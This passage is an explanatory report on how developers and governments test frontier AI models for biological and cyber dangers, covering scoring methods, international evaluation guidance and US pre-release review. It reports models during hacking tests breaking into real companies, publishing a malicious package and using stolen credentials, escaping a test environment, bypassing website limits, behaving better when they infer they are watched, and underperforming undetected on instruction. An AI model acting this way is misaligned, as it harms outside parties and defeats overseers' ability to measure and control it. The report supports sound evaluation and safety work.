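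In a similar exercise for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The three teams with general microbiologists did almost as well as the two with plant disease specialists, and the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans apart. This suggests the model can make up for much of the missing expertise. But every team had the model, so without an unaided comparison group the exercise couldn't measure how much it added. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but their opinion is weaker evidence than an unaided group's results would be.

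### How developers test hacking ability

Hacking tests are easier to score automatically, because an attack either works or fails. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic writes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it started with 40 of these challenges in February 2025, from a public collection called Cybench.

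Newer tests use flaws from real software. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model can earn up to 16 points per flaw for progress from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. ExploitGym is broader, with 869 flaws in browsers, the Linux operating system and other programs. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built it with collaborators including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported using both tests in September 2026.

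Testers use simulated networks to see whether a model can carry out a longer attack, in which each step depends on earlier ones. CyScenarioBench, from the security firm Irregular, has ten such scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, compared with six for OpenAI's previous model. The UK government's AI Security Institute also ran long simulated attacks with Astra.

OpenAI went further and let Astra attack widely used software in a laboratory, with experts supervising but not allowed to offer ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and broke into it after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. In Irregular's own tests, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Differences in the targets or the resources may explain this,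 since OpenAI allowed Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents.

Such results can affect what a company does with a model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework. It later concluded that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet have the safeguards required at that level.

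### Why the method changes the result

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a task each time it tries. Its chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent.

One developer could therefore report a 10 percent success rate by allowing one attempt, while another could report 65 percent for the same model by allowing ten. Even with ten attempts, a tester has a 35 percent chance of seeing no success and missing the ability entirely. Ten straight failures are still consistent with a true success rate as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

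The 65 percent figure assumes that attempts are independent. If a model scores 10 percent because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, extra attempts won't help. Repetition is also more useful to some attackers than to others. A hacker can run an attack a hundred times and see at once which attempt worked, but someone growing a pathogen may need weeks and expensive materials for each attempt, and may not be able to tell which one worked.

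Differences of this kind make the two companies' results hard to compare.

| Test | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 58%, against a warning level of 22.1%, the average expert's score | 56%, or 63% if refusals count as correct, against a warning level of 31%, a score that about one expert in five exceeds |
| ExploitBench | Complete attacks in 222 of 410 runs (54%) | 100%, with full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely |
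| ExploitGym | Time limits of two and six hours | Limit on the amount of text the model produces, but not on time |

Differences in scoring could account for most of the gap between Astra's 100 percent on ExploitBench and Mythos 5.1's 54 percent. If every run had the same independent 54 percent chance of success, a model would break about 98 percent of the flaws within five attempts. Mythos 5.1 would probably score lower than that under OpenAI's rule because the flaws vary in difficulty, but its score could still be much closer to Astra's.

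Scores also depend on how much time a model has and whether it is prompted to continue. In half of Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, the test software prompted Mythos 5.1 to keep trying whenever it stopped early. This raised its average score from 11.8 to 12.6 out of 16.

Safeguards have a larger effect on scores. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63 percent correctly but refused many of the others. If each refusal counts as a correct answer, its score rises to 90 percent, well above OpenAI's warning level of 80 percent. OpenAI makes this adjustment because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of its scores, which is less cautious because the model might do better on the questions it refuses than on those it answers.

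Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, but its scores can still understate what the model can do. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks, and OpenAI's scored lower than the ordinary Astra on a test of protein function (0.35 against 0.40). OpenAI therefore calls its results a lower bound on the model's abilities. The European code sensibly requires testers to be at least as good as likely attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, but compliance is hard to verify when nobody knows how much ability remains hidden.

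### How the methods spread

Testing methods have spread in large part through specialist organisations that serve several developers at once, so a developer that hires one gets methods already used on its rivals' models. SecureBio, Dyno and Irregular have supplied tests to both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR evaluated models from both companies before release in 2026, according to its *Updates*.

Shared software also helps. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Public benchmarks come with programs for running and grading the tests, and users can correct those programs. OpenAI found that the grader for SEC-bench Pro, a public test of finding software flaws, could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI built a better grader and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

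The Frontier Model Forum's influence is harder to see. It publishes papers on how its members assess dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI's report on Astra cites a 2025 paper only to explain why the company keeps its detailed biological scenarios secret.

Governments began writing general guidance later. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI institute, CAISI, said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March on a draft guide, AI 800-2. The voluntary guide covers tests that a computer can run and score. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to research on the reliability of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and may succeed on one run and fail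 on the next. In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 models to demonstrate a statistical method for showing how uncertain a benchmark score is.

The guidance documents have started to refer to one another. In July NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document on running evaluations. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, and it refers readers to NIST's draft and a METR protocol for problems specific to testing agents. Hacking tests depend heavily on agents, so NAAIMES leaves some of the hardest questions about them to other documents.

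None of the laws and codes described so far requires a developer to use NIST's draft or a Forum paper. California's SB 53 comes closest, because it has a clause on national standards and industry best practices. Neither the law nor the European code names particular tests, so each company still decides which test shows that its model has reached a threshold. A promise to test is therefore more definite than in 2023 mainly because outsiders now know which tests to ask about. A company that stopped using the virology questions would attract attention but not clearly break a rule.

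### Where the tests fall short

Many tests become too easy within a year or two. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Anthropic has retired CyberGym, a hacking test, for this reason, and OpenAI has retired two of its own. There is also little left to measure on a test in which the model attacks an old version of the Firefox browser, because Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts.

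The loss of easy tests adds to the ambiguity that Anthropic cited when it revised its policy. OpenAI has the same problem with its four tests of whether a model could help a novice. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of them, and OpenAI may soon retire two of those three because they are nearly saturated. OpenAI applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

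Memorizing published flaws during training can inflate a model's score. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw it had memorized. OpenAI suspects that such memorization inflated Astra's perfect score, so it built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's results on that version are better evidence of skill than the original 100 percent. It still did much better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws.

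A leak can also come from the test itself. OpenAI gave models a group of five proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without saying how many would. Some early versions of Astra worked out that only one would, from the phrase "single_true" in the test environment's settings. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that tries to prevent leaks by testing models on data they cannot have seen. The programme starts with models that interpret images, so it doesn't yet address biological or cyber threats.

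Models may also behave differently when they infer that they are being tested. Upstox, an Indian financial news site, reported Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was being evaluated and generally followed safety expectations more closely when it inferred that it was. Anthropic considered the effect moderate and did not think the effect was hiding important problems. In capability tests, the concern is that a model will deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could do this without being reliably detected.

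Even an honest, uncontaminated score may be a poor measure of real harm. One SecureBio test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks companies run on synthetic DNA orders. Anthropic plans to stop using it because the automatic grader can pass designs that would not work in a laboratory and reject some that might. When SecureBio tested Astra, one answer was the first to earn full marks on a similar test, but the expert reviewers were unsure whether the plan would work in practice.

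OpenAI's newer tests partly solve this problem by using unpublished laboratory results, so the model has to predict what happened. But they replace the dangerous task with safe stand-ins, such as a well-studied human protein or viruses that infect only bacteria. OpenAI set the warning levels for its three newest tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. These levels are informed guesses about where danger begins, so a score below them doesn't prove that a model is safe.

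### When the tests themselves caused harm

To find out what a model is capable of, testers remove its safeguards and give it tools, time and a reason to keep trying. These conditions also make the test more dangerous. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

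All three involved capture-the-flag challenges in test environments from Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access. Anthropic's instructions also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and continued.
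- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's stolen credentials to go further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

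Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it revised this account, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

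The incidents also exposed a gap in Anthropic's other tests. Its pre-release checks had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted way to solve it. Researchers then built one, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautioned that these results might not predict behaviour outside a simulation.

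On 31 August Anthropic published the practices it had asked every outside organisation to adopt before testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out several steps:

1. Run the test in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and verify this every time.
2. Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.
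3. Check that the challenge has a solution, because a model that can't solve it may look for one outside the exercise.
4. State the permitted targets and actions as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the network is misconfigured, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
5. Monitor the model throughout, and end the run if it leaves the permitted area.

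These practices bind testers more tightly than NIST's guidance does, because Anthropic can refuse access to anyone who doesn't follow them. Under the four-part test, they come close to regulation for an evaluator whose work depends on access to Claude. They bind Anthropic much less, since it wrote and can change them. Anthropic also hired METR to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

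The practices cover hacking tests, but similar problems have appeared elsewhere. In October, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Testers can also be attacked. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

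A hacking test without internet access is safer, but it is less like a real attack and may underestimate what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for one test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A standard for conducting tests would have to specify how much risk to accept for the sake of realism. Anthropic's list leaves this to case-by-case discussion with each evaluator.

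### Should everyone use the same tests?

A common test would let governments and customers compare models, which they can't easily do when one company counts every run and another counts the best of five. Developers would also find it harder to choose an easy test or a favourable scoring rule. More people would look for mistakes in the test, as OpenAI did with SEC-bench Pro's grader, and smaller companies wouldn't have to invent their own.

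The main objection is that developers would train their models for the test. When METR examined Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, the model did markedly better than earlier ones at speeding up the training of a small language model, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained it on similar tasks. The model remained below expert level on tests that required more judgement.

A developer may prefer a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, since a high one can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. It could train the model to refuse questions like those on the test, but the model might still answer the same questions when they are asked in a different form. A threshold based on how often a model answers restricted questions, like xAI's, is especially vulnerable to this tactic. Counting refusals as correct answers, as OpenAI does, removes the benefit of training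 the model to refuse.

Developers could share the method and keep the questions secret. They would all allow the same number of attempts, use the same tools and handle refusals the same way, while the testers regularly replaced the questions. OpenAI does something similar when it tests resistance to manipulation. Half the prompts come from an automated attacker whose prompts it did not use in training. Secrecy would make it harder to train models to the test, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. A developer that held the secret questions would also still be grading its own model. National AI institutes, which have no models to sell, could hold the questions instead.

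## Joint testing by national AI institutes

If each AI institute tested models in its own way, governments would find the results as hard to compare as two companies' system cards. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, have been working on a common method since 2024. They have run at least three joint exercises, and in July 2026 they finished their first written guidance, which is voluntary.

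### From safety to measurement

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI institutes around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link such institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

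In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably also played a part, since Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names that year. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says American participation is meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government with those aims can support better measurement without taking a position on how dangerous AI is.

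### The joint exercises

The first exercise, in late 2024, was a pilot in which American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part.

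In the second exercise, testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. Human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the automated grader about whether an answer was safe, so differences between languages could partly reflect the grading.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (UK AI Security Institute, *International joint testing exercise*). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations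 Across Domains"* presents the work as a step towards common best practices.

Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* recalls that agents had difficulty with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. They might invent information or misjudge who was entitled to see something. Agents were also hard to grade because people differ about what a situation calls for, so automated and human graders could reach different verdicts. For example, copying a colleague's medical appointments into a team calendar may be useful in one office and a privacy breach in another. Singapore's institute explored the problem further in a smaller exercise with one partner, using more realistic tasks.

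The British account of the third exercise and the Australian account of the second each list nine participants. Neither list includes the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten countries.

### Choices that change a score

The network drew on its members' work for its July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which separates how a model produces answers from how testers grade them. Testers comparing models should always grade answers the same way, but whether they should also use identical prompts and settings depends on what they want to know.

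Suppose two institutes test the same model. One uses a fixed prompt and reports a score of 40 percent, while the other adapts the prompt to the model and reports 60 percent. Both scores can be right, because the first measures how the model does with that prompt and the second comes closer to measuring its full ability. A government worried about misuse needs the second score, but a company choosing between two products may prefer the first.

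| Choice | How it can change the result | What the network recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | More effort generally improves performance, at a higher cost | Report the setting with the score |
| Hosting provider | The same model may run in a compressed form or accept less text | Name the provider and investigate large differences from published scores |
| Safeguards | Refusals can hide an ability | State whether they were on, and describe any attempts to get round them |
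| Automated grader | It can make systematic mistakes | Compare its verdicts with human judgements on a sample |
| Internet access | The model may look up the answers | Turn it off unless the test needs it |

Chance matters as well. In an example from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent. A second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

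√(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.87 × 0.13/100) ≈ 0.05,

or about five points, so chance could easily produce a gap of four. If each model answered its own random sample of questions, each sample would need about 610 questions before a four-point gap became statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces that number.

The network's advice on elicitation makes small tests even less precise. A tester who keeps changing the prompt until the score rises may end up with a prompt that suits only those questions. The network therefore suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions to adjust the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. On a 100-question test, this could leave 30 questions for the final score, and a score of 83 percent would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, compared with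 about 7 points on the full test. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, since testers would not need to give up such a large share of the questions on a very large test.

### What the members agreed and left open

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. The network agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and check transcripts for errors. They should try to estimate performance realistically, which can mean either a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. Reports should treat each evaluation separately, give its uncertainty and explain the main findings to non-specialists. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

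This is good advice for almost any kind of measurement, which probably made it easier to agree on. It does not specify which questions to ask, how many attempts to allow or what score should cause concern.

Members left five questions open:

- whether evaluators should start from a theory of how an ability could lead to harm
- what to test first when money and staff are limited
- what to publish and what to keep secret
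- how flexible a report template should be
- how to test a complete AI system as well as the model inside it

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the answers that several institutes had published by July. France's institute advised evaluators to identify the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if the light tests show something. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions. These are the views of individual members and do not bind the others.

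The Canadian institute addressed secrecy in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry ministry, ISED. It favours openness by default, including about an evaluator's ties to the developer, but would withhold dangerous material, successful methods of defeating safeguards, and many of the test questions. Withholding only a few questions is not enough, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar training material. The institute suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes, and for the developer.

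*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Both countries host frontier developers. An institute in a country without them may have to rely on another institute's summary of a test it cannot repeat.

The members did not settle how to standardise reports. The Canadian institute expects evaluators to use templates more often, including one from CAISI, but warns that rigid templates could encourage developers to game the tests.

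### Would one government accept another's result?

If governments accepted one another's tests, a developer could test a model once for all ten members. Kenya could rely on an institute that had access to the model before release. But one institute's mistakes would also spread to the others. If a test has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability, two independent tests would both miss it only 4 percent of the time. If the second institute accepts the first one's result instead, the chance stays at 20 percent. Repeating the test would not help much either if both institutes used the same flawed method.

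Neither the February points nor the July guidance commits a member to accept another member's results. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two governments could agree that a model scored 60 percent on a biology test and still disagree about whether it was safe to sell. Nor does it cover uplift trials or expert assessments, which provide some of the most direct evidence about biological risk. NIST announced in February that CAISI would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for high-quality measurement. CAISI could still use a foreign institute's findings under that approach, but NIST didn't promise that it would.

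The members' documents have converged more than their official decisions. According to NIST, the February consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, and the July guidance openly builds on NIST's draft. The guidance also refers to the European code of practice, which requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results to apply outside the test. The guidance can't have shaped the code, which came a year earlier. But the AI Office, which belongs to the network and can fine developers under the AI Act, could use the guidance to judge whether a company had tested properly. That would give the guidance regulatory force that it lacks on its own.

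For now, the guidance does poorly on the four-part test. It describes fairly specific steps, such as keeping full logs and recording the exact version of the model, but it includes no inspection or penalty, and evaluators are free to ignore it. It is also written for outside evaluators, so developers will most likely encounter it through the testers they hire. A customer or regulator could change this by requiring tests that follow the network's method, without any new agreement among the ten members.

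### Declarations without a common measure

Companies and governments also made broader promises in 2026, some of them at the February summit in Delhi. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI", a reference to the summit's seven themes), the French AI safety group CeSIA argued that voluntary principles are bound to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored. CeSIA would prefer an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. Such an agency could set common red lines for AI and verify that developers respected them.

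The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, relates more closely to the network's work. The signers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, according to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. The declaration gives the network a role in making results comparable, but doesn't specify the format, choose tests or set a date.

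Developers that signed also promised to disclose their models' known risks and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training. Their promise on outside testing is weaker because they agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that lets outsiders see very little could argue that it is already doing what it promised.

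The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Sakana AI. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian text does not.

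Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc also points to the lack of shared risk limits, and CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The criticism is fair, but if the signers produce a standard format for results, outsiders could compare how companies test even without agreed limits.

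The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December are less useful to a tester. They came from a September meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland and later confidential talks organised by a British foundation. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists their themes, which include human accountability, "prudence at the frontier" and a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that, under the principles, humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

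It isn't entirely clear who is committed to the ten principles. The Ditchley Foundation says participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed to them. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that calls several of these companies signatories. The difference has little practical effect, since it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise of prudence. The foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers still had to put them into practice by testing and monitoring systems and making clear who is accountable at each stage.

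### China's position

China is not a member of the network and has not signed the Paris Call, but it has taken part in international talks on AI safety, including the 2023 Bletchley summit. The Ditchley Foundation also included Chinese participants in a discussion it held before the summit. Joining the network would be harder, because one of its founding members now says it participates partly to counter authoritarian influence.

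Members can still test Chinese models whose weights are public, without help from the developer or from Beijing. They can run the same questions with the same settings on Chinese and American models and compare the results. To test a model that a Chinese company has not yet released, they would need the company's cooperation, and the joint guidance gives the company no reason to cooperate.

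## United States government testing before release

American companies have stronger reasons to let their own government test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in 2024, and other leading developers did the same in May 2026. A month later, the government also began to influence when companies could release models and who could use them, although Congress had never given it general power to approve AI models.

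### Testing agreements and the alarm over Mythos

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with NIST, which houses the AI institute now called CAISI. Under the agreements, NIST would get access to the companies' major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers. The companies still decided when to release a model.

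In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company chose not to release it to the public. It gave Mythos to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities.

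The White House then considered a review system that would give the government early access to such models. On 5 May, before officials had decided, many of the other leading developers made their models available to CAISI for testing before release, the James Madison Institute noted that week. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* says the Google and Microsoft agreements were for national security.

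### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let developers do three things:

1. Ask whether a model they are building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.
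2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Choose those partners together with the government. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

An unsigned draft had set the review period at 90 days, according to IAPP. Even the shorter review could delay a public launch by more than 30 days, because the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they can have it before the public does. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

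The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the disclaimer applies to only one section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the disclaimer didn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company could not sue under the order if the framework became mandatory in practice.

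The government was also becoming more secretive about its own tests. Hsiao (2026) wrote on 10 June that the administration had told the Commerce Department's evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, and the related Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a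 filing in the nonprofit's lawsuit for records on the government's oversight of AI. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

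In the weeks before Fable's launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK institute and private testers. Together with Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, writes that the US government had "reviewed and cleared" the model. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention a clearance, so the government may have tested the model without approving its release.

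In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. The returned model had new safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models. The government obtained these changes through private talks and did not publish a standard that another company could follow.

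### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, without any public order, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the restriction. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

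The 2024 testing agreements gave the government access to models. With GPT-5.6, the government also influenced which customers got early access, and OpenAI waited for government approval before selling the model to everyone else.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order had called for the benchmark to be classified but did not require secrecy for the rest. An unnamed official told Axios that the material was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

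Axios also reported some of the framework's contents, which Protect Democracy summarises. The framework covers only closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently doesn't define either condition clearly. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with a record of everyone who used it, and the company would restrict its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

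If this account is right, a review could slow a company's research as well as its launch, because its staff would have only limited use of their newest model for up to a month. Anthropic's trial of a similar wait lasts 14 days. Excluding open models is hard to reconcile with a concern about hacking, because a company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall an open one that people have downloaded.

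In August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that nearly all the important content was redacted. In early November the White House's cyber office refused to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

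### What legal powers the government has

No federal statute requires a company to get permission before releasing an AI model. According to Just Security, a mandatory permit without plausible backing in a statute "would be immediately frustrated by the courts". But the government has several older powers that it could try to apply to AI.

| Power | What it allows | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Require a licence to send controlled technology abroad or release it to a foreigner | Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export |
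| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict certain foreign transactions in an emergency | An exemption for "informational materials" may cover AI models |
| Defense Production Act | Give defence contracts priority, support critical production and collect information from industry | None of these powers clearly covers compulsory testing of a model |
| Communications Act of 1934 | Regulate communications | Ball and Frazier think courts would reject such a stretched reading |
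| Supply chain risk designation | Keep a company out of government supply chains | A judge ruled its use against Anthropic illegal |

Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, has firmer legal support than the model reviews. Executive Order 14409 called for it, and the White House launched it in July. It relies on a 2015 statute that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let that statute expire.

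#### Whether using Fable counts as an export

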